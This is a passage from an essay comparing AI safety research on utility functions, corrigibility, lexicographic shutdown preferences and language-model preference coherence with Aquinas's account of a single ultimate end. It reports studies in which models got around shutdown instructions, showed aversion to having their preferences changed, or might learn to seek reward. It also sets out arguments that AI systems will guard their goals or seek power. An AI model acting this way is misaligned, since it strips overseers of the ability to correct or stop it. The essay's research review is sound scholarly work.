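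Nayebi also allows for an AI that has learned its utilities imperfectly or plans imperfectly. The chance of a safety failure is then at most a constant times the size of the error. With the weights above, the constant is 3.2, so a combined error of 0.01 allows at most a 3.2 per cent chance of failure. But this bound requires the utility estimate to be nearly right in every possible situation. A small average error isn't enough, because the estimate could still be badly wrong in a rare emergency.

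The guarantee is harder to extend to many rounds. The proof has to show that an AI that disobeys once can't gain enough later to make up for it. Those later gains include rewards for future deference, so increasing the weight on deference also increases what the AI could gain by disobeying now. Nayebi finds that the weights alone suffice only if a reward in the next round counts for less than a third as much as the same reward now, and sometimes it must count for even less. For an AI that plans further ahead, designers would also have to cap its rewards.

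If someone tampers with the AI, no general method can determine whether the altered version will *ever* behave unsafely, though Nayebi shows that people could check a limited number of steps. The paper suggests ways to measure each head in current language models, such as tests of factual accuracy for truthfulness. Its results are proofs about a game, not tests of a working system.

### Incomplete and layered preferences

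Nayebi assumes that the AI has a usable measure of how well it does its task. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, by Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, begins with an AI that has to learn from a human's choices what she wants. The AI can act on its best guess, do nothing, or defer to her. If she always chooses what is best for her and the AI is uncertain what that is, it does best to defer. If she sometimes makes mistakes and the AI is certain what she wants, it never does best to defer, because deferring only gives her a chance to choose wrongly.

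In each of 1,000 simulations, the AI learned from 30 error-prone choices. It never deferred when it kept only a single best estimate of what the human wanted, but it sometimes did when it also tracked its uncertainty.

Forcing people to choose between options they cannot compare makes this problem worse. A woman with no fixed way to weigh price against quality may pick a cheap product today and a good one tomorrow. If an AI assumes she can rank all the options, her choices will seem like mistakes, which gives the AI a reason not to defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues therefore propose letting people answer that two options are incomparable, and having the AI represent people's preferences with several utility functions.

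They want obeying a shutdown instruction to take strict priority instead. They cite tests in which language models available in 2025, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes got around a shutdown instruction so that they could finish a set of tasks. Suppose designers give an AI a bonus of 10 for obeying such an instruction, and each unfinished task is worth 4. The AI will obey if it has two tasks left, but not if it has three. Any finite bonus fails if there are enough tasks. An infinite bonus fails too, because infinity plus 4 is no larger than infinity plus 1, so an AI that obeyed would have no reason to do its tasks well.

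Benavoli and colleagues separate the AI's objectives into two layers. The upper layer records only whether the AI follows the human's instruction about shutdown, which may be to stay on or to switch off. The lower layer records how well the AI does its tasks. No number of tasks can outweigh the upper layer, and the AI can still tell a good result from a bad one. Thornley's proposal relies instead on preferential gaps, which leave the AI with no preference about when shutdown happens.

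Benavoli and colleagues' model takes the human's instruction as given, so it does not cover an AI that persuades the human not to give it. Nayebi's truthfulness head would help, although an AI can also mislead people with true statements. Benavoli and colleagues also leave open how to build the layers into a real system, and they doubt that an AI could easily learn them from examples. If the examples omitted what the human had said about shutdown, the AI would learn a general preference for shutting down or staying on, whichever was more common in the examples.

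### Training a language model to put safety first

In *SPA*, Huang, Wang and Zhang (2026) trained language models with a lexicographic rule. Their method, Self-Priority Alignment, needs no human ratings. A model writes several answers to a risky question, scores each one for harmlessness and helpfulness, and uses the scores to write an improved answer. The researchers remove questions on which the model's scores seem unreliable. They then pair the remaining answers and train the model to favour the more harmless answer in each pair, or the more helpful one if the two are equally harmless.

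They tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, with GPT-4o as the judge. The best scores in these tests were close to 10. The average scores before and after training were as follows.

| Training questions | Test questions | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRLHF | SafeRLHF | 9.62 → 9.90 | 5.23 → 7.14 |
| SafeRLHF | JailbreakTrigger | 9.07 → 9.80 | 4.99 → 6.35 |
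| SafeRLHF | WildGuard | 8.22 → 9.29 | 6.11 → 5.26 |
| WildGuard | WildGuard | 8.22 → 8.85 | 6.09 → 6.22 |

Harmlessness rose in every test. Helpfulness rose in three and fell in one, where the model had trained on a different set of questions. The training changed accuracy on a standard test of general knowledge by no more than about two percentage points.

These are good results for a method that aims to improve both qualities, but they are weaker evidence that a strict priority works. Huang and colleagues describe the method as an approximation to lexicographic optimization, and some of its steps reduce the effect of the priority. They keep a question only if the improved answer beats all the others on both qualities, so comparing it with any of them involves no conflict between the two. They also give a pair of answers more influence when the answers' total scores differ more. If one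 answer scores 9 for harmlessness and 4 for helpfulness, and another scores 7 and 6, both total 13 and the pair has no influence. Yet the more harmless answer in this pair is less helpful, so the model could have learned from it to put harmlessness first.

Huang and colleagues don't judge their results lexicographically either. On the WildGuard questions, training the model to imitate the preferred answers raised harmlessness to 9.79 but reduced helpfulness to 3.20. By a strict safety-first rule, this beats their full method, which scored 8.85 for harmlessness and 6.22 for helpfulness. They prefer the full method for its overall balance, and they compare it with other researchers' methods partly by a weighted average that counts harmlessness five, ten or twenty times as much as helpfulness. This seems sensible, but it suggests they would accept slightly less safety for a large gain in helpfulness.

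### Tiny risks

A lexicographic agent ranks its objectives and never gives up any amount of a higher one to gain on a lower one. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of a robot whose highest rule is not to kill. Driving always carries some chance of killing someone, so the robot might refuse to take the car to fetch coffee. Walking is not perfectly safe either. If the robot can reduce the risk by checking its route again, it will keep checking, and the coffee will matter only if two plans carry exactly the same risk. This will hardly ever happen when risks can take any value, so in practice an agent with two objectives will pursue only the higher one.

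Benavoli and colleagues reply that shutdown is an easier case than killing because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for its effects, as when a pilot is ready to take over from an autopilot. The upper layer then checks only whether a plan obeys, and many plans tie because they all do. This is a good reason to put only simple requirements at the top. But an AI may be uncertain whether a plan will leave the off switch working. If the upper layer ranks plans by their probability of obeying, the AI will again put all its effort into removing tiny risks.

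Designers could instead tell the agent to ignore small differences in risk. But if it does this whenever it compares two plans, its preferences can go in a circle. Suppose it ignores differences of less than 1 point of safety:

| Plan | Safety | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 |
| B | 0.6 | 2 |
| C | 1.2 | 1 |

It prefers A to B and B to C, because in each pair the difference in safety is too small to count and the first plan is more useful. But it prefers C to A, because C is safer by 1.2 points. Someone could use these preferences as a money pump.

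A fixed threshold avoids the circle. Huang and colleagues describe their aim partly as reaching an acceptable level of safety before improving helpfulness. The coffee robot could then drive if the risk were below, say, one in a million. But it would have no reason to make the trip safer once the risk was under that limit, and it would refuse an enormous benefit that raised the risk slightly above it. Most people would trade some risk for some benefit both above and below the limit, and a designer who wants an AI to do the same has to decide how much benefit a given amount of safety is worth.

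### Whether large weights restore one utility function

Nayebi calls the five-headed design lexicographic, but the AI maximizes the expected value of a weighted sum, so it has one utility function. Its preferences satisfy continuity, so it would accept a small enough risk of a loss on a higher head to avoid a loss on a lower one. With weights of 6 for truthfulness and 5 for low impact, a 1 per cent chance of telling a lie lowers its expected score by 0.12 points, while a certain side effect of the smallest size lowers it by 2.5. It would therefore risk the lie to prevent the side effect, which a truly lexicographic agent would not do. This choice never arises in Nayebi's game, where the safety heads never conflict because the AI can always wait, tell the truth and avoid side effects all at once.

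Nayebi also proves that no single reward can make an AI corrigible in every environment of a certain kind. This doesn't show that the heads must remain separate, because in those environments the AI can rewrite its own reward to a higher value and gets positive rewards in situations that people consider catastrophic. In the game with many rounds, Nayebi's AI also maximizes the total of a single number. It behaves better because that number rewards deference and truthfulness, not because it has more than one number.

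Separate heads can still help engineers, who can test a measure of truthfulness on its own and find out which head failed when something goes wrong. This is much harder with a single learned score. These benefits remain even if the AI adds the heads' outputs together at the end.

Large weights can also imitate a lexicographic ordering if the lower objectives are bounded and differences on the higher ones can't be arbitrarily small. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that a simpler single reward may be enough for a particular task in a known environment. But weights can't reproduce the ordering when the number of tasks has no limit, as in the shutdown example, or when risks can be arbitrarily small, and the lexicographic agent then has no single real-valued utility function.

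Such an agent is a counterexample to the claim that every coherent agent must have a utility function, unless violating continuity is itself incoherent. The money pump for continuity does not show that it is, because the pump involves no guaranteed loss. But the agent still ranks all its options in one order, and its highest objective settles every choice except a tie. An AI built as Benavoli and colleagues propose would be less unified. It would put obeying instructions about shutdown above everything else. In its other tasks, it would leave some options unranked because the person it serves has not ranked them.

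## Tests of whether language models have one utility function

Nobody writes a utility function into a language model, so researchers must infer from its choices whether it has one. If there is pressure towards coherence, as Grace predicts, a single function should fit the choices of more capable models better than those of less capable ones.

### One scale for 500 outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 language models released by the end of 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed a model two outcomes at a time, asked which it would prefer, and allowed only the answers A and B. In most experiments they asked each question ten times with the outcomes in each order, because the order sometimes affects a model's choice.

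A model may choose one outcome seven times and the other three. To allow for this, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a Thurstonian model, in which each outcome has an average utility μ, and its utility on any one occasion varies around that average with variance σ². The chance that the language model chooses x over y is then:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the two averages differ by 1 and each variance is ½, the chance is Φ(1), or 84 per cent. If the averages are equal, it is 50 per cent.

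The fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. In random groups of three outcomes, the largest models had cyclic preferences less than 1 per cent of the time. More capable models also came closer to valuing a lottery at its expected utility, even when they had to work out the probabilities themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was close to the average utility of each Democratic candidate winning, weighted by their chances. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

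Some of the utilities were ones that no developer would have chosen. Mazeika and colleagues looked for numbers of lives to which GPT-4o assigned equal utility, and calculated that it would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models were also more averse to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed. This fits Omohundro's prediction that AI systems will protect their utility functions, although it doesn't show that the models would resist having their preferences changed.

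This is good evidence that one ranking summarizes many of a model's choices. It is weaker evidence for completeness, because a model that must answer A or B cannot report that it has no preference. Some models always answered A on hard pairs, whichever outcome came first. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over the two orders, counted the result as indifference, and found that this improved the fit. But a model with a preferential gap could answer in the same way. To distinguish a gap from indifference, researchers would have to improve one outcome slightly and check whether the model then prefers it, as an indifferent model would.

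### Trade-offs and small improvements

A model might rank kayaks above asteroids and still have no settled way to weigh one thing it wants against another. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) studied such trade-offs in eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each model played a game in which choosing 1, 2 or 3 earned that many points, and the stated goal was to earn as many as possible. In five versions, choosing 3 also brought a drawback: reduced computing power, restricted capabilities, shutdown, human oversight or a risk of deletion. In a sixth, choosing 2 also brought free time. The drawback or benefit ranged in size from 0 to 10, and each model answered 50 times at each level.

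For each of the 48 combinations of model and version, they fitted a logistic regression:

log-odds of choosing 3 = β₀ + β₁ × level

The model is as likely to choose 3 as not when the level is −β₀/β₁. For GPT-4o, this level was 3.9 for deletion risk and 7.3 for oversight, so it gave up points at a lower level of deletion risk than of oversight.

The level made a statistically significant difference in 23 combinations. To count as meaningfully coherent, a model also had to change its choices by enough and in one direction, either gradually or in one sharp switch. Five combinations (10.4 per cent) met this standard, 17 showed weak trade-offs, and 26 showed none.

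These figures mostly measure whether models make trade-offs, not whether a utility function can represent their choices, so they contradict *Utility Engineering* less than they seem to. A model that chooses 3 every time is following the instruction to maximize points. Mikaelson and colleagues would classify it as making no trade-off, but a utility function that values only points would represent its choices perfectly. Claude Opus 4.1 took the three points when there was no risk of deletion and refused them at every level of risk, as an agent with a lexicographic ordering might. In 22 combinations, the choices changed irregularly as the level rose, which is harder to reconcile with one utility function, although some of these changes were small enough to be chance. Mikaelson and colleagues accept that their cut-offs were somewhat arbitrary, and they could not carry out the threats or give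 a model free time.

Mikaelson and colleagues also tested whether models avoided the drawbacks for the sake of points. A model might avoid shutdown only because it could not score while it was off. If so, telling it that this was the final round should make it more willing to choose 3. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices hardly changed, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose 3 less often. GPT-5's aversion to restricted capabilities was no longer statistically significant, which they take as partial support for the points explanation. But the estimated effect shrank only from −0.20 to −0.16, and they collected 10 answers per level instead of 50, so the smaller sample could explain the loss of significance.

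In *Incoherent Values?* (2026), Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar looked for inconsistency among outcomes that differ only slightly. They took statements from *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, for example by making a recession deeper or milder. They kept 100 of these seven-step "ladders" after people and another model checked them. They then had models choose between every step and each of 30 fixed statements, 20 times each. If a model prefers a mild recession to a deep one, it should choose the mild one over any fixed statement at least as often as it chooses the deep one.

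Each model therefore produced 3,000 series of seven win rates, and a series passed if the rate never fell from one step to the next. Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5 per cent of the series passed, ranging from 10.1 to 80.1 per cent. Yet when the models compared two steps of one ladder directly, they chose the better one 97 per cent of the time.

Six models took the test both with and without reasoning, which means writing out a line of thought before answering:

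| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning helped five of the six models. Size did not help consistently, since the middle-sized GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 in both conditions. This result conflicts with the finding that coherence grows with scale, but it rests mainly on three sizes of one model. Ajayi and colleagues add that developers often train small models to imitate larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

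The pass rate is also an imperfect measure of coherence. A series fails if the win rate drops from 90 to 85 per cent, even though the model still prefers both versions to the fixed statement and its preferences contain no cycle. A version of GLM-4.5 with no assistant training had the lowest pass rate, 10.1 per cent, yet 87 per cent of its series had a statistically significant trend. Conversely, a model that rejects all seven versions every time passes, because its win rate stays at zero. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, and its win rates were notably flat.

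So a model can fail many ladders even if its preferences are rarely cyclic. Three outcomes drawn at random from a list of 500 will usually differ a good deal in utility. Neighbouring steps on a ladder are close in utility, so small shifts in how a model weighs them can reverse their order. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) found something similar when twelve models chose between investments with different returns and risks. The choices were almost perfectly transitive, but moving an option to another position, or adding a third option that was clearly worse, changed how strongly a model preferred one investment to another. The ranking stayed fairly stable, and the shifts affected choices only when the model was nearly indifferent.

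### Preferences that do not act as incentives

Even a consistent ranking might affect only a model's answers to questions about preferences. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. They first repeated the method of *Utility Engineering* with outcomes such as saving the lives of people of a given nationality or religion, saving animals, and adopting government policies. For each model and subject, a single utility ranking predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of the choices held back for testing.

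They then asked the models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese into English. The models were competing for a prize. If a model's text won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which came from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. Three other language models judged pairs of texts without knowing which outcome went with which. Zhou and Ackerman also tried other ways of changing the quality of the writing:

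| Text that might win more often | Compared with | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written for a high-ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Written after a plea for effort | No plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Written as a "world-class" writer or translator | A "skilled" one | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Written for a harmful outcome | No stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

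The models wrote better essays when asked to, but not when the reward was an outcome they preferred. A larger utility gap between the two outcomes made no difference, nor did letting the models reason before writing. They wrote no better to save 1,000 lives than in a competition with no stated outcome.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that a model's preferences motivate it in other tasks. Their experiment supports this for writing quality. It doesn't show that the preferences are unreal, since a conscientious translator may care more about one charity than another and translate equally well for both. The models may also not have believed the sponsor was real. But they wrote worse when success would fund something harmful, so the stated outcome could affect their work. Zhou and Ackerman picked harmful causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid,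 so a learned reluctance to help could explain this result.

Models usually name their highest-utility painting, which is compatible with Zhou and Ackerman's finding because naming a painting is still a choice between outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman challenge the inference that such choices reveal a goal that directs other behaviour. A model can rank saving pandas above saving frogs without writing an essay for the sake of the pandas, just as a person's merely habitual end need not direct what she is doing now. The effect may also depend on the task. In another 2026 study, which Zhou and Ackerman summarize, Slama and colleagues found that preferences predicted the donation advice models gave and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

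### Several rankings in one model

A Thurstonian model treats inconsistency in a language model's choices as noise around a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this assumption in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, using seven language models with downloadable weights and up to 35 billion parameters. The language models compared every pair within four sets of 50: jokes by how funny they were, cities by population, isotopes by half-life, and people by which one a runaway car should hit. They judged each pair in four wordings and both orders.

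The test relies on a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. Write P(i, j) for the rate at which the model chooses i over j. If P(i, j) and P(j, k) are both at least ½, then:

P(i, k) ≥ the larger of P(i, j) and P(j, k)

When deciding whom to sacrifice in the path of the car, GPT-OSS 20B, a small OpenAI model, chose a male athlete over a male executive, and the executive over an old woman. It should therefore have chosen the athlete over the old woman at least as reliably as it made either of those choices, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman. To use invented figures, if the first two rates were 60 and 70 per cent, the third should have been at least 70 per cent, so a rate of 20 per cent would be a shortfall of 50 points.

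Some shortfalls will occur by chance in any limited sample, so Chawla and colleagues averaged the shortfalls over all groups of three and compared the result with 1,000 simulated sets of choices from a single noisy ranking. The real shortfalls were significantly larger in nearly every combination of model and task, even when the wording and order of the options stayed fixed. The average excess over the simulations varied greatly. With wording and order fixed, it was typically about 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas, but almost nothing for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations.

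This result doesn't refute every model with a single ranking, although Chawla and colleagues present it that way. Their simulations assume equally noisy utilities, whereas *Utility Engineering* gives each outcome its own variance. Suppose outcomes X, Y and Z have average utilities of 1.2, 1 and 0, and variances of 8, ½ and ½. By the formula above, X is chosen over Y 53 per cent of the time, Y over Z 84 per cent, and X over Z only 66 per cent. These rates break the condition even though there is one ranking. Unequal noise can't produce a full cycle, however, because the outcome with the higher average is always chosen more than half the time. The athlete, the executive and the old woman form such a cycle, so they are stronger evidence against a single ranking than the average shortfall is.

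Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model contains several rankings and that one of them decides each answer. If three equally likely rankings put the same people in these orders, the overall choices form a cycle although no ranking does:

1. Athlete, executive, old woman
2. Executive, old woman, athlete
3. Old woman, athlete, executive

The athlete ranks above the executive in two of the three rankings, the executive above the old woman in two, and the old woman above the athlete in two, so the first of each pair wins two thirds of the time. An agent made of subagents with vetoes is different, because it has no preference when its subagents disagree.

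In their statistical model, each ranking gives every item a score θ. When a ranking is in charge, the language model chooses by a coin toss with probability α and otherwise tends to choose the item with the higher score:

P(i over j) = α/2 + (1 − α) × 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

The overall rate is the average of these probabilities, weighted by how often each ranking determines the choice. To check whether the extra rankings were just fitting noise, Chawla and colleagues repeatedly left out a fifth of the pairs and predicted them from the rest. In most cases, the mixture predicted at least as well as a single ranking. It improved predictions most for the car dilemmas and half-lives, and little or not at all for jokes and populations.

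A model can use several rankings without having several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B used about three rankings for city populations, where there is a correct answer. Denver was 41st of the 50 cities in its main ranking but third in two others. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to confusion about particular cities. They do find distinct values in human answers to the car dilemmas. The most common ranking prioritizes children and pregnant women, while another prioritizes doctors and executives. The rankings of some language models are harder to interpret, and Chawla and colleagues have no independent check that they correspond to anything inside a model.

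The mixture needed only one ranking in eight of the 28 combinations of model and task. One of these was Gemma 4 31B on the car dilemmas, even though its choices there failed the transitivity test. So failing the test is not enough to show that a model has several rankings. Chawla and colleagues note that noise affecting several comparisons together could produce similar patterns.

Chawla and colleagues' results conflict with *Utility Engineering* over whether the leftover inconsistency is only noise. They don't refute its claim that one utility function is a good approximation for large models, because a model's choices can fit one ranking well overall and still depart from it in a regular way, and because their study tested smaller models on different questions.

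### Reward as an aim common to many tasks

A model could also have a common aim that no list of outcomes would reveal. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for writing working code on one task and a correct proof on another. The model might learn to pursue each of these, or it might learn to pursue whatever earns the reward. Its behaviour usually looks the same either way, because the grader rewards what the user wants.

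Training on more varied tasks could make a model more likely to learn to pursue reward. A trick that helps only with spreadsheets will rarely be useful if spreadsheets are one task among thousands, but working out what the grader rewards could help with all of them. If this is right, developers who train a model on more kinds of task may unintentionally make its aims more unified. But the argument doesn't show that any existing model has learned to seek reward.

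A model that sought reward could still do badly on the preference tests. If it can't tell what a grader would want, reward gives it no reason to prefer a kayak to a horse, and its answers might vary with the wording. "Whatever the grader wants" also means something different in each task, much as happiness in general means different things for different people on the formal reading of Aquinas. But the claim that a model seeks reward is easier to test, because researchers can make the grader's wishes differ from everyone else's and see whose wishes the model follows.

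## What forces unity on an agent, and which agents it applies to

No published work seems to compare Aquinas's argument with the coherence argument directly. Sparks and Wright (2023), in *Human-Centered AI*, come closest. They contrast two models of a rational person that an AI assistant might use. In the economic model, a rational person has coherent preferences and takes the means to her ends, whatever those ends are. In the other model, which they draw from Aristotle, reason also judges whether the ends are good. But they ask how an AI should interpret the people it helps, not whether an agent must have a single end. We therefore have to compare the two arguments from their own texts.

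### Impossible, or only costly

Aquinas holds that nobody can have two ultimate ends at once because, on his account, to will something is to want it as good, either as one's complete good or as tending toward it. The philosopher Jennifer Frey takes happiness in Aquinas to be the "constitutive principle" of human action, meaning that it both defines action and sets the standard for it. Shelter has a similar role in houses. A house that lets in the rain is a bad house, and a structure that has nothing to do with shelter isn't a house. Likewise, someone who looks for happiness in the wrong place acts badly, but a movement that has nothing to do with happiness isn't a human action.

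An agent with cyclic preferences, by contrast, is possible, although she may lose money by trading in a circle. According to the coherence argument, she would do better with consistent preferences, and some pressure will therefore make her consistent. She doesn't need to have only one end for that. She could care about rest and friendship separately, as long as she trades one for the other consistently.

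The strength of an argument from losses depends on how large the losses are, and Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, doubts that they are large enough to make an AI fully coherent. A flaw in an agent's preferences usually does it little harm unless somebody knows about the flaw, wants to exploit it and can offer the right trades. Someone who wanted to take advantage of an AI could also lie to it or use a better understanding of the stock market, and coherent preferences wouldn't protect it from either. Removing every flaw would take effort and computing power that developers could use to make the AI better at something else.

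Bales gives the example of a company board with three directors. The first and second prefer X to Y, the second and third prefer Y to Z, and the third and first prefer Z to X. If the board decides by majority vote, its preferences are cyclic, although each director's are not. Many boards still decide by majority vote, despite strong competition between companies. Greater intelligence may not make an agent more coherent either. Bales cites evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do, perhaps because an agent that draws finer distinctions has more preferences to keep consistent.

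An AI might not want to build a coherent successor. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and could replace itself with a system that prefers A to C. The successor would sometimes pay to give up C for A, which the first AI considers worse. Bales concludes that AI systems will probably come closer to maximizing expected utility than they otherwise would, but not necessarily very close.

A defender of the coherence argument could try to use Aquinas's kind of necessity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) mentions the suggestion that some tendency to take suitable means to one's ends is part of what it is to intend, desire or act at all. If so, a system that constantly undid its own work would not be pursuing goals at all. This is plausible, but it requires only rough consistency, since someone who makes the usual choices in the Allais paradox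 still plainly wants money.

Aquinas has the opposite problem, since a claim about the nature of willing allows no exceptions. *Happiness and Freedom in Aquinas's Theory of Action* (2001) notes that many people think experience refutes him, because people often choose things they know will not make them happy. Aquinas could answer that a smoker who admits that cigarettes are making him miserable still wants the relief of the next one as something good. This answer defends the claim that the smoker acts for some good better than it defends the claim that he wants the cigarette for the sake of his complete good, which he believes he is damaging.

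### Whether the end comes before the choices

For Aquinas, the ultimate end comes first and moves a person to want everything else. The claim that an AI maximizes expected utility is less definite about what comes first. As Bales points out, it could mean that the AI stores a utility function, calculates the expected utility of each option and picks the highest. It could also mean that the AI acts as if it did this, whatever happens inside it. He considers only the second meaning, because it is enough for predicting behaviour and the coherence argument by itself supports nothing stronger.

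If a utility function is only a summary of choices, it can't be what moves the agent to make them. In Article 1 of *Man's Ultimate End*, Aquinas makes a related argument that an act of willing can't itself be the ultimate end. The first thing a person sees can't be her own seeing, because she has to see something, such as a colour, before there is any seeing to notice. In the same way, she has to want something before she can want to want it. Similarly, an agent couldn't begin by wanting utility in the "as if" sense, because until it prefers one thing to another, there is nothing for the utility function to summarize.

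An AI that does store a utility function is more like the agent Aquinas describes. Suppose a travel program assigns a value to Fifi's being in Rome, and calculates the value of a taxi from how much it would help her get there. If we delete the value for Rome, the program assigns no value to the taxi and stops looking for one. This is close to Aquinas's principle that when each thing in a series depends on the one before it, taking away the first takes away the rest.

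But the stored function could have one term for Rome and another for saving Fifi's money. The program adds the two terms when it chooses, yet it does not value either for the sake of the total. Ackrill's golfer putts because putting is part of golf, and might have no interest in it otherwise. Someone who favours the inclusive reading might reply that the terms are likewise parts of a whole, but the program would value Rome just as much if we removed the term for money. The function does explain the program's choices, but it explains them by two ends rather than one.

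### What each argument has to add

On the formal reading of Aquinas's ultimate end, everyone seeks happiness in whatever he pursues. An objection to the argument about AI is that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. In both cases the single end seems to fit any conduct, and therefore to predict nothing about what an agent will do.

Defenders of both arguments can rescue cases that look inconsistent in the same way, by describing them more finely. Bales points out that an agent that pays to trade in a circle is coherent if it wanted each thing only at the moment it got it. A man who gives up riches for pleasure, and then pleasure for riches, is likewise consistent on the formal reading, because he sought happiness first in one and then in the other.

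Bales says that to predict what an AI will do, we have to narrow down which utility functions it could have. We could study what current training methods produce, or argue that successful systems will tend to have fairly simple functions. We also have to narrow down what the AI believes. A robot that carries an umbrella may want to stay dry and expect rain, or it may want to get wet and believe that umbrellas attract rain. *Math for AI safety* (2026) says that a theory able to predict an agent's effective utility function from its training would be an important advance, which implies that nobody has one yet.

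Some writers hope to predict part of an AI's behaviour without such a theory. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) starts, as Omohundro did, from things that are useful for almost any goal, and concludes that we can expect a minimally rational agent to want many of them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) replies that an agent may not pursue power even if power would make its goals easier to achieve. A violinist could practise more if she stole her neighbour's savings, but this hardly shows that she will steal them. To predict whether she will, we would still need to know what she wants, including how much she cares about her neighbour.

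Aquinas adds content in two ways. First, he names the thing in which a particular person seeks fulfilment. If we know that a man seeks it in food, and we know what he believes about the local restaurants, we can predict how he will spend many of his evenings. Bales asks for the same kind of information, and we have to get it in the same way, by finding out about the man. Second, Aquinas gives an account of where fulfilment really lies, and so of what people should want.

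Sparks and Wright illustrate the difference between the economic and Aristotelian models with the example of Ebenezer, who works tirelessly for money and neglects his relationships and other interests. His preferences are consistent, so an AI that used the economic model would help him get richer. An AI that used the Aristotelian model would take his true objective to be the right amount of money, handled well, as part of a good life. The second AI might serve Ebenezer better, but the first AI's description of him is more useful for predicting whether he will be in the office on Sunday.

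Aquinas thinks that all human beings by nature want to exist, to live and to know the truth, so we can predict something about a stranger's wants just from knowing that she is human. The coherence argument doesn't support similar predictions about an AI, because the axioms of decision theory don't imply that it wants anything in particular.

### Exchanging one end for another

Aquinas holds that a person can exchange one ultimate end for another but can never have both at once. Many writers on AI conclude that a coherent agent will instead protect the goals it has, because, as *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains, it judges even a change to its utility function by its current function. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) imagines an AI that makes paperclips and considers switching to thumbtacks. It needs some standard for comparing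 the two goals, and if that standard is how many paperclips will result, it will reject the switch.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that the switch would be irrational. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons). The usual argument relies only on means-rationality. But once the AI has given up paperclips as a goal, it can fail to pursue them without violating means-rationality. They call this a timing problem because there is no time at which the AI violates it.

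A critic could object that the AI still wants paperclips when it picks an option that will produce fewer of them. In any case, a claim about what is rational does not settle what an AI will do. If a program takes whichever action it expects to yield the most paperclips, it will reject the switch, whether or not it is rationally required to. Its goal could still change without its choosing, for example if its developers trained it further.

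Aquinas is closer to the AI argument than he first appears, because he also thinks one aim is fixed: nobody can give up wanting to be fulfilled. People can change only where they look for fulfilment, and the fixed aim gives them a reason to do so. A man who gets rich and is still dissatisfied has learned that riches were not what he wanted. The paperclip maker can't be disappointed in this way, because it doesn't want paperclips for the sake of anything else.

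Developers could build an AI with a similar structure. Sparks and Wright discuss systems whose objective is to learn what people want and help them get it. Such an assistant might spend a month looking for cheap flights to Rome, discover that Fifi would rather be with her friend, and cancel the search. Its pursuits would change completely while its utility function stayed the same. It would also have the usual reason to resist anyone who tried to make it stop caring what Fifi wants.

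Aquinas's view and the AI argument differ most over whether a person can change his end without having learned anything. Aquinas thinks that a believer can know that his fulfilment lies in God and still turn to something else by a mortal sin. Judged by the end he had before the sin, this is the worst exchange he could make. Aquinas thinks it is possible because a person is free to attend to what is attractive in the lesser good. The AI argument assumes that an agent's present ranking of outcomes determines its choice, so such an agent could sin only by miscalculating.

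### Arrows and artefacts

In Article 2 of *Man's Ultimate End*, Aquinas says that every agent, human or not, acts for an end, because an agent that did not tend toward some definite effect would have no more reason to do one thing than another. But only rational agents direct themselves to their ends. Animals are directed by something else, as an arrow is by an archer, because without the concept of an end they cannot order means to one.

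In Article 8, Aquinas asks whether all other creatures share in the ultimate end of human beings. He answers that God is the end of everything, but only rational creatures attain this end by knowing and loving God. The rest attain it by resembling God, because they exist, live, or perceive. If an AI has no reason or will, it would belong with a stone, which resembles God by existing. The argument that a will has one ultimate end would then not apply to the AI.

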